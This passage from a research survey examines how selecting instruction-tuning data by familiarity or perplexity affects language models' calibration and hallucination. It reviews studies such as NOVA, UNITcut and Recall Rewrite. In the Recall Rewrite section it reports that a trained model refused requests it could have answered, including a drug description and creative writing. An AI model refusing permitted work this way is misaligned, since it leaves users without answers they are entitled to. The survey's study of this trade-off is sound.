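Accuracy rose by only 1 to 5 points. In Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy didn't change. So tuning can raise a model's confidence even on questions where it taught the model nothing, much as training on OBQA questions the model already knew raised its confidence on other tests. On a second multilingual benchmark, however, tuning slightly improved Mistral's calibration, lowering its ECE from 0.150 to about 0.13.

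Label smoothing over the whole dataset barely reduced accuracy in Huang and colleagues' experiments, which seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that a penalty on unknown examples does harm. Perhaps broad instruction data contains few of the facts that the benchmark depends on. Huang and colleagues didn't separate familiar examples from unfamiliar ones, so their results show that general instruction data can cause overconfidence, but not that the familiar examples are responsible.

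Results on longer outputs are harder to interpret. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests 12 confidence measures on six models fine-tuned on translation, question answering and maths. It uses "calibration" to mean how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, which is closer to AUROC than to ECE. Fine-tuning worsened calibration in this sense for 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and measure, and improved it for 104.

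That near-even split may be partly an artefact, because the entropy scores don't seem to have been reversed before the comparison. High entropy means low confidence, and the reported results for average token probability and average token entropy move in almost exactly opposite directions (by 0.626 and −0.638 for one model on question answering). With average token probability alone, ranking improved in 13 of 18 cases and got worse in five, four of them in maths. Confidence on question answering and maths was also slightly higher for questions that resembled the training data, which fits the idea that familiarity raises confidence whether or not the answer is right.

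### Repeated epochs

Developers who select a small subset often train on it several times, which can cause overconfidence whatever the subset contains. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tuned LLaMA-7B for three epochs on each of two instruction datasets. ECE grew as training continued in almost every setting. The increase was slight with LoRA, often around 0.001, while full fine-tuning made calibration visibly worse.

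Sumit and colleagues tested repetition more directly. The table shows drift after five rounds and the share of the model's entropy, measured on its own answers, that remained after each round. A share below 1 means the model was becoming more certain of what it wrote.

| Training in each round | Entropy kept | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, two epochs | 0.795 | +0.049 |
| All answers, one epoch | 0.944 | −0.017 |
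| Random half, two epochs | 0.881 | −0.003 |

The paper attributes most of the loss of entropy to fitting each answer twice. The last two rows support this, because the model lost more entropy when it saw each answer twice, even though the number of steps was the same. But the drift figures point to the amount of training instead. Halving the number of steps removed the overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, whether or not the model saw any answer twice. For a developer with a fixed subset, training for fewer epochs reduces both repetition and steps, so the distinction matters mainly when comparing subsets of different sizes.

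In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, the ranking measure (where 1 is perfect and 0 is random) fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, average token probability rose on 53% of outputs between consecutive epochs, but quality improved on only about a sixth of those. A developer who chooses the number of epochs by accuracy alone could easily stop when confidence is a poor guide to quality.

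Avoiding repetition altogether can hurt performance, at least for reasoning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained base models on long worked solutions for a fixed 51,200 updates. Olmo 3 7B averaged 39% on three hard benchmarks after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, compared with 17% after one epoch on 51,200. Part of the gain came from models learning to finish their responses. Those trained for 32 epochs completed 89% of responses within the length limit, compared with only 24% for those trained for one epoch.

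With more epochs, the entropy of Olmo's predictions on held-out solutions fell and its loss on them rose, the usual signs of overfitting. But accuracy rose so much that the extra confidence could have been partly justified. Kopiczko and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so testing this would require an ECE or Brier score on the final answers. Until then, a developer training a reasoning model on a small subset has good reason to train on it for multiple epochs and to check calibration separately.

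### Narrow data

Lack of variety in the training data may also harm calibration. Zhu and colleagues compared Alpaca with OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, using samples of the same size. They measured ECE on ordinary text prediction, on the first token of names in Wikipedia text, and on MMLU. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration most. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than before tuning, but this gain disappeared with further training.

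Zhu and colleagues presume that the difference comes from diversity. A language model generated Alpaca from 175 seed tasks. When plotted by meaning, Alpaca's responses form dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's are spread more evenly.

But familiarity could also explain these results. Text written by one language model is usually more predictable to another than text written by volunteers, so Alpaca's responses probably had lower perplexity. They may also have differed in length and accuracy. To separate these causes, an experiment would need to use responses from a single source, match them for perplexity and length, and vary only the range of tasks.

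Huang and colleagues use a theoretical result from other researchers to suggest how narrow data might do harm. The result puts an upper bound on a classifier's error and calibration error on new kinds of data. The bound is tighter when the classifier's internal features vary independently of one another, because it depends on the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix, which is close to zero if some features are nearly redundant. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning can make features less diverse. If a model comes to represent many different questions in much the same way, it has less information for judging which of them deserve lower confidence.

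Huang and colleagues didn't measure feature diversity, so this remains a hypothesis. It matters for IFD because the highest-ranked examples cover a narrow range of tasks. Training on an IFD-selected subset could therefore worsen calibration through lack of variety, even while the subset's less predictable responses keep the model's confidence down.

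## Direct tests of selected data for hallucination

The experiments with short questions control familiarity closely, but most instruction data consists of longer responses that mix many facts. A few studies have trained models on selected parts of such data and checked the statements in the models' answers. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares IFD with NOVA, a method it introduces for selecting familiar examples.

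### How NOVA selects examples

NOVA combines two measures of familiarity with a measure of quality. For each instruction, the base model generates 10 responses at a temperature of 0.7, with a few solved examples in the prompt to help keep the responses coherent.

One measure is how consistent these responses are. Si and colleagues represent each response by the model's final-layer activations at the last token. They treat the 10 vectors as draws from a normal distribution in *d* dimensions with covariance matrix Σ, and compute its differential entropy:

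$$F_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{2}\log\big((2\pi e)^d \det \Sigma\big)$$

The closer together the vectors lie, the lower the entropy, and low entropy suggests that the model has a settled answer. (Anyone who reimplements this will have to adjust the formula. Ten vectors can't span the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-3-8B's activations, so the determinant is zero unless one adds a small constant to the matrix. The paper doesn't describe such a step, and its simplified formula also drops a logarithm.)

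The other measure, $F_{\text{res}}$, reflects how many of the 10 responses agree with the target response in the dataset. Two responses go into the same group if a small language-inference model predicts that each implies the other. $F_{\text{res}}$ is the share of the 10 responses in the group that best matches the target. If seven responses to the question about Australia mean "Canberra" and three mean "Sydney", the target "It is Canberra." scores 0.7. Familiarity is $F_{\text{res}}/F_{\text{ins}}$.

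Agreement works well for short answers, but two long responses rarely imply each other in full. The model could write 10 sensible answers to "Describe how to impress a customer" and none might match the target, however well it knows the subject. Si and colleagues' examples show this bias. The most familiar example in Alpaca asks for a word opposite in meaning to "assured", with the answer "Doubtful", while the least familiar asks for five songs for a summer party. So this measure, like IFD, depends on how open-ended a task is, but it favours the short, constrained answers that IFD ranks low.

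Si and colleagues measure quality with a small reward model. They trained it on 3,751 Alpaca examples that language experts had revised, using the edit distance between the original and the revision as the target. They rank the whole dataset by familiarity and by quality, average each example's two ranks, and keep the examples with the best averages.

### IFD and NOVA on factual tests

Si and colleagues tuned LLaMA-3-8B for three epochs on each subset of Alpaca. To measure hallucination, they had each model write 500 short biographies. GPT-3.5 split these into single statements and checked them against a reference source. FActScore is the percentage of statements the source supported. LongFact scores longer answers about objects and concepts the same way. MT-Bench is GPT-4's rating of general answers, shown here on a scale of 100.

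| Training data | FActScore | Statements per biography | LongFact | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 42.4 | 17.1 | 83.1 | 51.9 |
| IFD, 5% | 48.1 | 21.0 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| IFD, 10% | 43.2 | 20.5 | 82.8 | 57.2 |
| IFD, 15% | 42.2 | 19.4 | 82.7 | 56.0 |
| NOVA, 5% | 50.3 | 17.9 | 87.6 | 60.5 |
| NOVA, 10% | 46.8 | 18.4 | 85.4 | 56.6 |
| NOVA, 15% | 45.9 | 18.7 | 85.1 | 57.2 |

NOVA had the highest factual scores at every size. Si and colleagues argue that quality-focused filters, including IFD, may select unfamiliar knowledge and so encourage hallucination on LongFact. Their results only weakly support this. With 5% of the data, IFD beat the full dataset by 5.7 points on FActScore and by 0.8 on LongFact. Across the paper's 12 combinations of dataset, base model and subset size, IFD scored below the full dataset once on FActScore, by 0.2 points, and five times on LongFact, by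 at most 0.8. LongFact had only 240 questions here, so gaps this small could well be due to chance.

The number of statements is a better reason for concern. IFD selection made each statement more likely to be true, but it also made the model write more of them, so each biography had slightly more unsupported statements. Multiplying the number of statements by the unsupported share gives about 9.8 unsupported statements per biography after training on all of Alpaca, 10.9 after IFD selection at 5% and 8.9 after NOVA selection at 5%. On Alpaca-GPT-4, the figures are 18.6, 20.9 and 16.7.

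Neither the main results nor the appendices include a random subset of equal size, so part of the gain could come from training for fewer updates. For both methods, FActScore falls as the subset grows, which fits this explanation. A random 5% subset might also have beaten the full dataset.

Si and colleagues came closest to a control when they selected 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4 using the quality model alone. This subset gave a FActScore of 43.7, compared with 41.9 for the full dataset, 46.7 for IFD and 50.5 for NOVA. They also tried generating the 10 responses at a temperature of 0, which makes them all identical and the consistency measure useless. The resulting 5% subset scored 43.6. If a random subset would score about the same as these two, IFD selection reduces the share of false statements. But a quality filter could easily be worse than random, since polished responses tend to contain more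 detail, so IFD's effect on factual accuracy in biographies remains unknown.

In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B scored higher on TruthfulQA when fine-tuned on 10,000 examples selected by IFD than when fine-tuned on random subsets. The gain was 2.4 points with data from Alpaca-GPT-4, 1.5 with WizardLM and 12.3 with the step-by-step reasoning data. These results are mildly encouraging for IFD, though TruthfulQA covers only popular misconceptions.

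### Familiarity alone

Si and colleagues added the quality model because selecting by familiarity alone hurt instruction-following. Every row of the table except the first shows LLaMA-3-8B after training on 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4.

| Selection | FActScore | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Quality only | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Familiarity only | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Both (NOVA) | 50.5 | 64.6 |
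| NOVA without the consistency measure | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| NOVA with perplexity instead of consistency | 48.4 | 62.2 |

Without the quality model, FActScore rose by 5.1 points and MT-Bench fell by 16. A model trained on a subset full of answers like "Doubtful" would learn little about writing a useful paragraph. This training may also have made the biographies shorter and vaguer, which would raise FActScore without making the model more accurate on any particular fact. The paper doesn't give the number of statements for this version, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from making fewer of them.

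In the last row, Si and colleagues tested likelihood as a measure of familiarity by replacing the consistency measure with the average perplexity of the model's own 10 responses. This scored 0.8 points higher than using neither measure and 2.1 points lower than the original method. Neither gap is large, given that FActScore varied between 49.4 and 51.2 when only the size of the inference model changed. The test differs from an ordinary perplexity filter, which scores the response in the dataset.

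NOVA's gain carried over to a larger model. LLaMA-3-70B had a FActScore of 60.9 when trained on the 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4 selected by NOVA, compared with 53.7 when trained on the full dataset. Its MT-Bench score was also slightly higher, at 74.3 compared with 73.2.

### Fifteen poor answers per model

Si and colleagues also report that NOVA reduces overconfidence. From each model's answers about objects in LongFact, they took the 15 with the lowest factual scores and computed the model's average perplexity on them. The NOVA model had high perplexity on these answers, which they interpret as low confidence in false statements.

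This is very little evidence about calibration. Each model has its own worst 15 answers, so the questions may differ between models. The perplexity of a long answer also depends mostly on its wording.

The bigger problem is that the test leaves out good answers. Suppose one model has a perplexity of 3 on its false answers and 1.5 on its true ones, while another has a perplexity of 3 on both. They would get the same result, although only the first model's confidence helps identify errors. NOVA may simply have lowered the model's confidence in all its answers. To find out, Si and colleagues would have needed a measure such as ECE over all the answers.

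### UNITcut: removing single claims

*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) filters individual claims, so that one unfamiliar fact doesn't require discarding the whole example. In its method, UNITcut, a language model splits each response into claims, the target model's probabilities determine which claims to delete, and a language model rewrites what is left.

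To score a claim, Wu, Ni and colleagues take the target model's most probable alternatives for each token. An inference model then labels each alternative as keeping the meaning, contradicting it or doing neither. The token's score is the probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning, divided by the probability of those that keep or contradict it:

$$\mathrm{CCP}(y_t) = \frac{\sum_{v \in \text{same}} p(v)}{\sum_{v \in \text{same or contradicting}} p(v)}, \qquad U(\text{claim}) = 1 - \prod_{t} \mathrm{CCP}(y_t)$$

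CCP stands for claim-conditioned probability, and *U* is the uncertainty of the claim. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.3, "Sydney" 0.1 and "located" 0.4. CCP leaves out "located" because it starts a different kind of statement. The score for "Canberra" is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, much higher than its plain probability of 0.3. CCP therefore excludes much of the surprise due to wording, which perplexity includes.

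Wu, Ni and colleagues delete every claim whose uncertainty is above the 75th percentile. This removes a quarter of the claims no matter how much the model knows, so a strong model could lose many facts it had learned. They apply the method only to requests for information, because the score is unreliable for tasks like reasoning and creative writing.

The table shows results for models trained on LFRQA, a dataset of long answers written by people. WildHalu questions are about entities from real user conversations, and about half of these entities have no Wikipedia page. The first four numeric columns show the percentage of claims that a fact-checking system supported.

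| Model | Biographies, original data | Biographies, UNITcut | WildHalu, original data | WildHalu, UNITcut | Change in informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 88.9 | −5.6 and −8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.6 | 54.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 | −7.8 and +5.3 |

UNITcut raised the supported share in all 32 comparisons, which covered both models, eight mixtures of training data and two tests. A judge model rated informativeness by choosing the answer it preferred, under instructions to ignore whether the answers were true. Informativeness fell in all 16 comparisons for Llama but rose in 11 of 16 for Qwen.

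UNITcut tests familiarity with better controls than NOVA, because it keeps the instructions and the number of examples the same. But it also shortens the responses and replaces human prose with a language model's. Deleting a random quarter of the claims and rewriting the responses in the same way could separate these effects from familiarity.

Wu, Ni and colleagues also tried keeping every claim in the training responses and adding a list of the uncertain ones at the end. Models trained this way learned to list the uncertain claims in their own answers. After training on LFRQA, Llama's lists separated claims with high and low CCP uncertainty in biographies with a balanced accuracy of 69%, where 50% is chance. But the lists separated false claims from true ones with a balanced accuracy of only 54%, and no setting in the study exceeded 56%. Classifying claims directly by their CCP scores, with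 the best possible threshold, reached at most 66%. A model can therefore learn to report its uncertainty fairly well even though its warnings do little to identify false statements.

### Recall Rewrite and the model's own answers

Becker and colleagues compared UNITcut with three other methods that fit training responses to the base model's knowledge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for five epochs on 3,468 first exchanges from OpenAssistant and tested every version on biographies and WildHalu.

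One of the methods, FLAME, replaces the dataset's answers to factual questions with the base model's own. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's answers but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. In their comparison, Si and colleagues use the name FLAME for a later stage of preference training, which raised FActScore on Alpaca from 42.4 to 47.2 but lowered MT-Bench from 51.9 to 46.7.

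Recall Rewrite, which Becker and colleagues introduced, goes back to the dataset's responses and tests the base model on each claim:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits the response into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. GPT-5-mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one.
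4. GPT-5-mini rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

About 79% of the factual claims in the data counted as known to Qwen3-4B-Base. The rewriting turned 302 responses into refusals. In the table below, the number of unsupported claims is calculated from the other figures, and supported shares exclude refusals.

| Training data | Biographies: refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | WildHalu: refusals | Share supported |
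|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 2 | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 6 | 73.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 1 | 80.1% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 0 | 81.2% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 55 | 84.2% |

FLAME's result suggests that selecting data for low perplexity may increase hallucination. A model's own answers are about as predictable to it as text can be, yet training on them slightly lowered the share of claims that were supported. The base model's answers include its mistakes, and training on them teaches the model to repeat those mistakes. Training would do the same with errors that pass a low-perplexity filter because the model assigns them high probability.

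The model trained with Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims on both tests, but it refused to write half of the biographies. It made 49% fewer supported claims and 78% fewer unsupported ones than the model trained on the original data. UNITcut reduced unsupported claims by about a third and lost almost no supported ones. Which method is better depends on how harmful a false statement is compared with a missing answer.

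Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported when they calculate FActScore, which makes Recall Rewrite look better than it otherwise would. The biography score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but the 252 refusals alone contribute 50.4 points. The average for the biographies that the model did write works out at about 52.

Most of the refusals were reasonable. The Recall Rewrite model refused to describe 248 people whom the ordinary model described, and for 224 of them, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were right. One was the Danish archer Maja Jager, whom the ordinary model called a Swedish singer. When both models answered, Recall Rewrite lowered the average number of false claims per biography from 15.6 to 8.0 and true ones from 14.7 to 10.3, so refusals don't explain the whole improvement.

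The model also refused some requests it could have fulfilled. It declined to describe the drug Lovenox, although all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about it were right. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. The training data contained refusals of similar requests because GPT-5-mini had sometimes judged that too little information was left, even when the knowledge test had removed little or nothing.

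The number of refusals in the training data makes a large difference. In a separate experiment, Becker and colleagues cut it from 302 to 100 and kept the same test for known claims. The model then refused only 66 biographies, and the supported share fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNITcut's 45.1%. It made far fewer supported claims than the UNITcut model (2,989 against 5,043). On WildHalu, its supported share was still slightly higher (82.8% against 81.2%). Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies therefore seems to come from teaching the model to refuse, rather than from a better test of what it knows.

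Questioning the model about each claim also introduces errors. Becker and colleagues found that 19% of the removed claims had no contradicting answers and failed only because too few answers clearly supported them. In one case, all five questions about when Warsaw became the capital asked for both the city and the year. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers but named the wrong city in three, so the method removed the claim. The method also removed some true claims that were unfamiliar to the model, as intended. For example, the dataset correctly says that dark matter makes up 85% of all matter, but the base model answered 27% every time, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy.

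The results were similar for a second model, OLMo 3 7B. Recall Rewrite raised the share of claims that were supported from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies and from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu. The number of supported claims in biographies fell from 5,347 to 3,730, and refusals rose from 3 to 120.

### Varying only the share of known claims

These comparisons change several things at once, so Becker and colleagues tried to vary only how familiar the factual claims were to the model. Every training set used the same instructions, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They chose which claims to keep in each answer so that 100%, 50% or none of the kept claims were known to Qwen3-4B-Base.

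| Known share of factual claims | Claims per training response | Biographies: refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | WildHalu: refusals | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

This is the most direct evidence that unfamiliar claims in ordinary instruction data cause false statements. Training on known claims alone raised the share of supported claims by about 12 points on biographies and 6 on WildHalu. The number of claims per response also varied, because there were too few unknown claims to keep it constant, but that difference seems too small to explain the whole result.

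The number of refusals changed even more than the supported share. All three models trained on the same 302 refusals, yet they refused to write 214, 13 and 4 biographies. When the training answers contained only known claims, a model could learn to answer if it knew the subject and refuse otherwise. That rule no longer fitted the data when many answers contained facts the model didn't know. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' view that models learn how to respond to unfamiliar questions from the unfamiliar examples in training.

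Nearly all of the harm, though, came as the known share fell from 100% to 50%, with almost no change from 50% to zero. The original data was about 79% known, and the experiment doesn't test whether raising that to 85 or 90% would help.

Familiarity can't explain all of Recall Rewrite's gain, either. Even when the rewritten data contained no known factual claims, the model trained on it had a higher supported share than the one trained on the original data, by 3.1 points on biographies and 2.4 on WildHalu. The rewritten data also had refusals, shorter responses and fewer examples, any of which could have helped.

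### Lowering confidence in risky claims

Deleting claims costs the model some useful detail. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, keep them and reduce the model's confidence in the risky ones. They mark the tokens that state facts and give each sentence a risk score between 0 and 1, which also covers the risk of any earlier sentence it depends on. They then add a penalty to the usual training loss:

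$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\alpha_t\,\big(-\log(1-p_t)\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the target token, *N* is the number of factual tokens, and $\alpha_t$ is the risk, so the penalty is largest for risky tokens that the model predicts with high confidence. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha_t$ to 0 if the target isn't the most likely token, or if scaling down its probability in proportion to the risk would make another token more likely. For example, if the target has a probability of 0.9 and a risk of 0.2, and the second most likely token has a probability of 0.05, scaling would lower the target to 0.72 and raise the other token to 0.14, so the penalty applies. If the target's probability and risk are both 0.5 and the second most likely token is at 0.3, scaling would lower the target to 0.25 and raise the other token to 0.45, so the penalty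 doesn't apply.

PRISM improved average factual scores over standard tuning, but only modest penalties did so without reducing general ability. Two of the factual tests give the model retrieved passages, so they partly measure how well it uses evidence. They don't measure whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### ECE after selection

No published study appears to compare the ECE of a model trained on an IFD- or perplexity-selected subset with that of a model trained on a random subset of equal size. Sumit and colleagues come closest by comparing confident and random halves, but they selected from the model's own answers and measured average overconfidence rather than ECE. The direct evidence on selected data concerns false statements and refusals.

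Several groups have already trained the models needed for such a test. *Task-Specificity Score* (Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh, 2026) compared perplexity and IFD selection with random selection on three datasets, using subsets of 5%, 15%, 45% and 75% and three base models of about a billion parameters or less. It measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge, MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. *Rethinking Data Selection* also used accuracy to compare perplexity selection with random selection. On multiple-choice tests, evaluation software usually picks the answer with the highest probability, so it already computes the probabilities that ECE requires. Adding ECE to these studies would take little work and almost no extra computing.

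The choice of benchmark would affect how small a difference the test could detect. If a model is right about 40% of the time, the standard error of its accuracy is about 1.7 points on TruthfulQA's 817 questions and 0.4 points on MMLU's roughly 14,000. A two- or three-point change in overconfidence could therefore be clear on MMLU but too small to detect on TruthfulQA.

Variation between training runs also makes it harder to measure the effect of data selection. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports ECE for a small classifier trained on 5% to 100% of a dataset, with several random seeds at each size. ECE was 9.6% with a tenth of the data and 4.1% with a fifth, but it didn't fall steadily as the data grew, and differences between sizes were about as large as the spread between seeds. A language model might give steadier results, because the classifier's confidence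 was rescaled on held-out examples, only 14 of them at the smallest size. Still, one run on an IFD subset and one on a random subset could easily differ by several points of ECE even if the selection had no effect.

The direction of any effect could also differ between models, as it did for instruction tuning in Ganesh and colleagues' tests.
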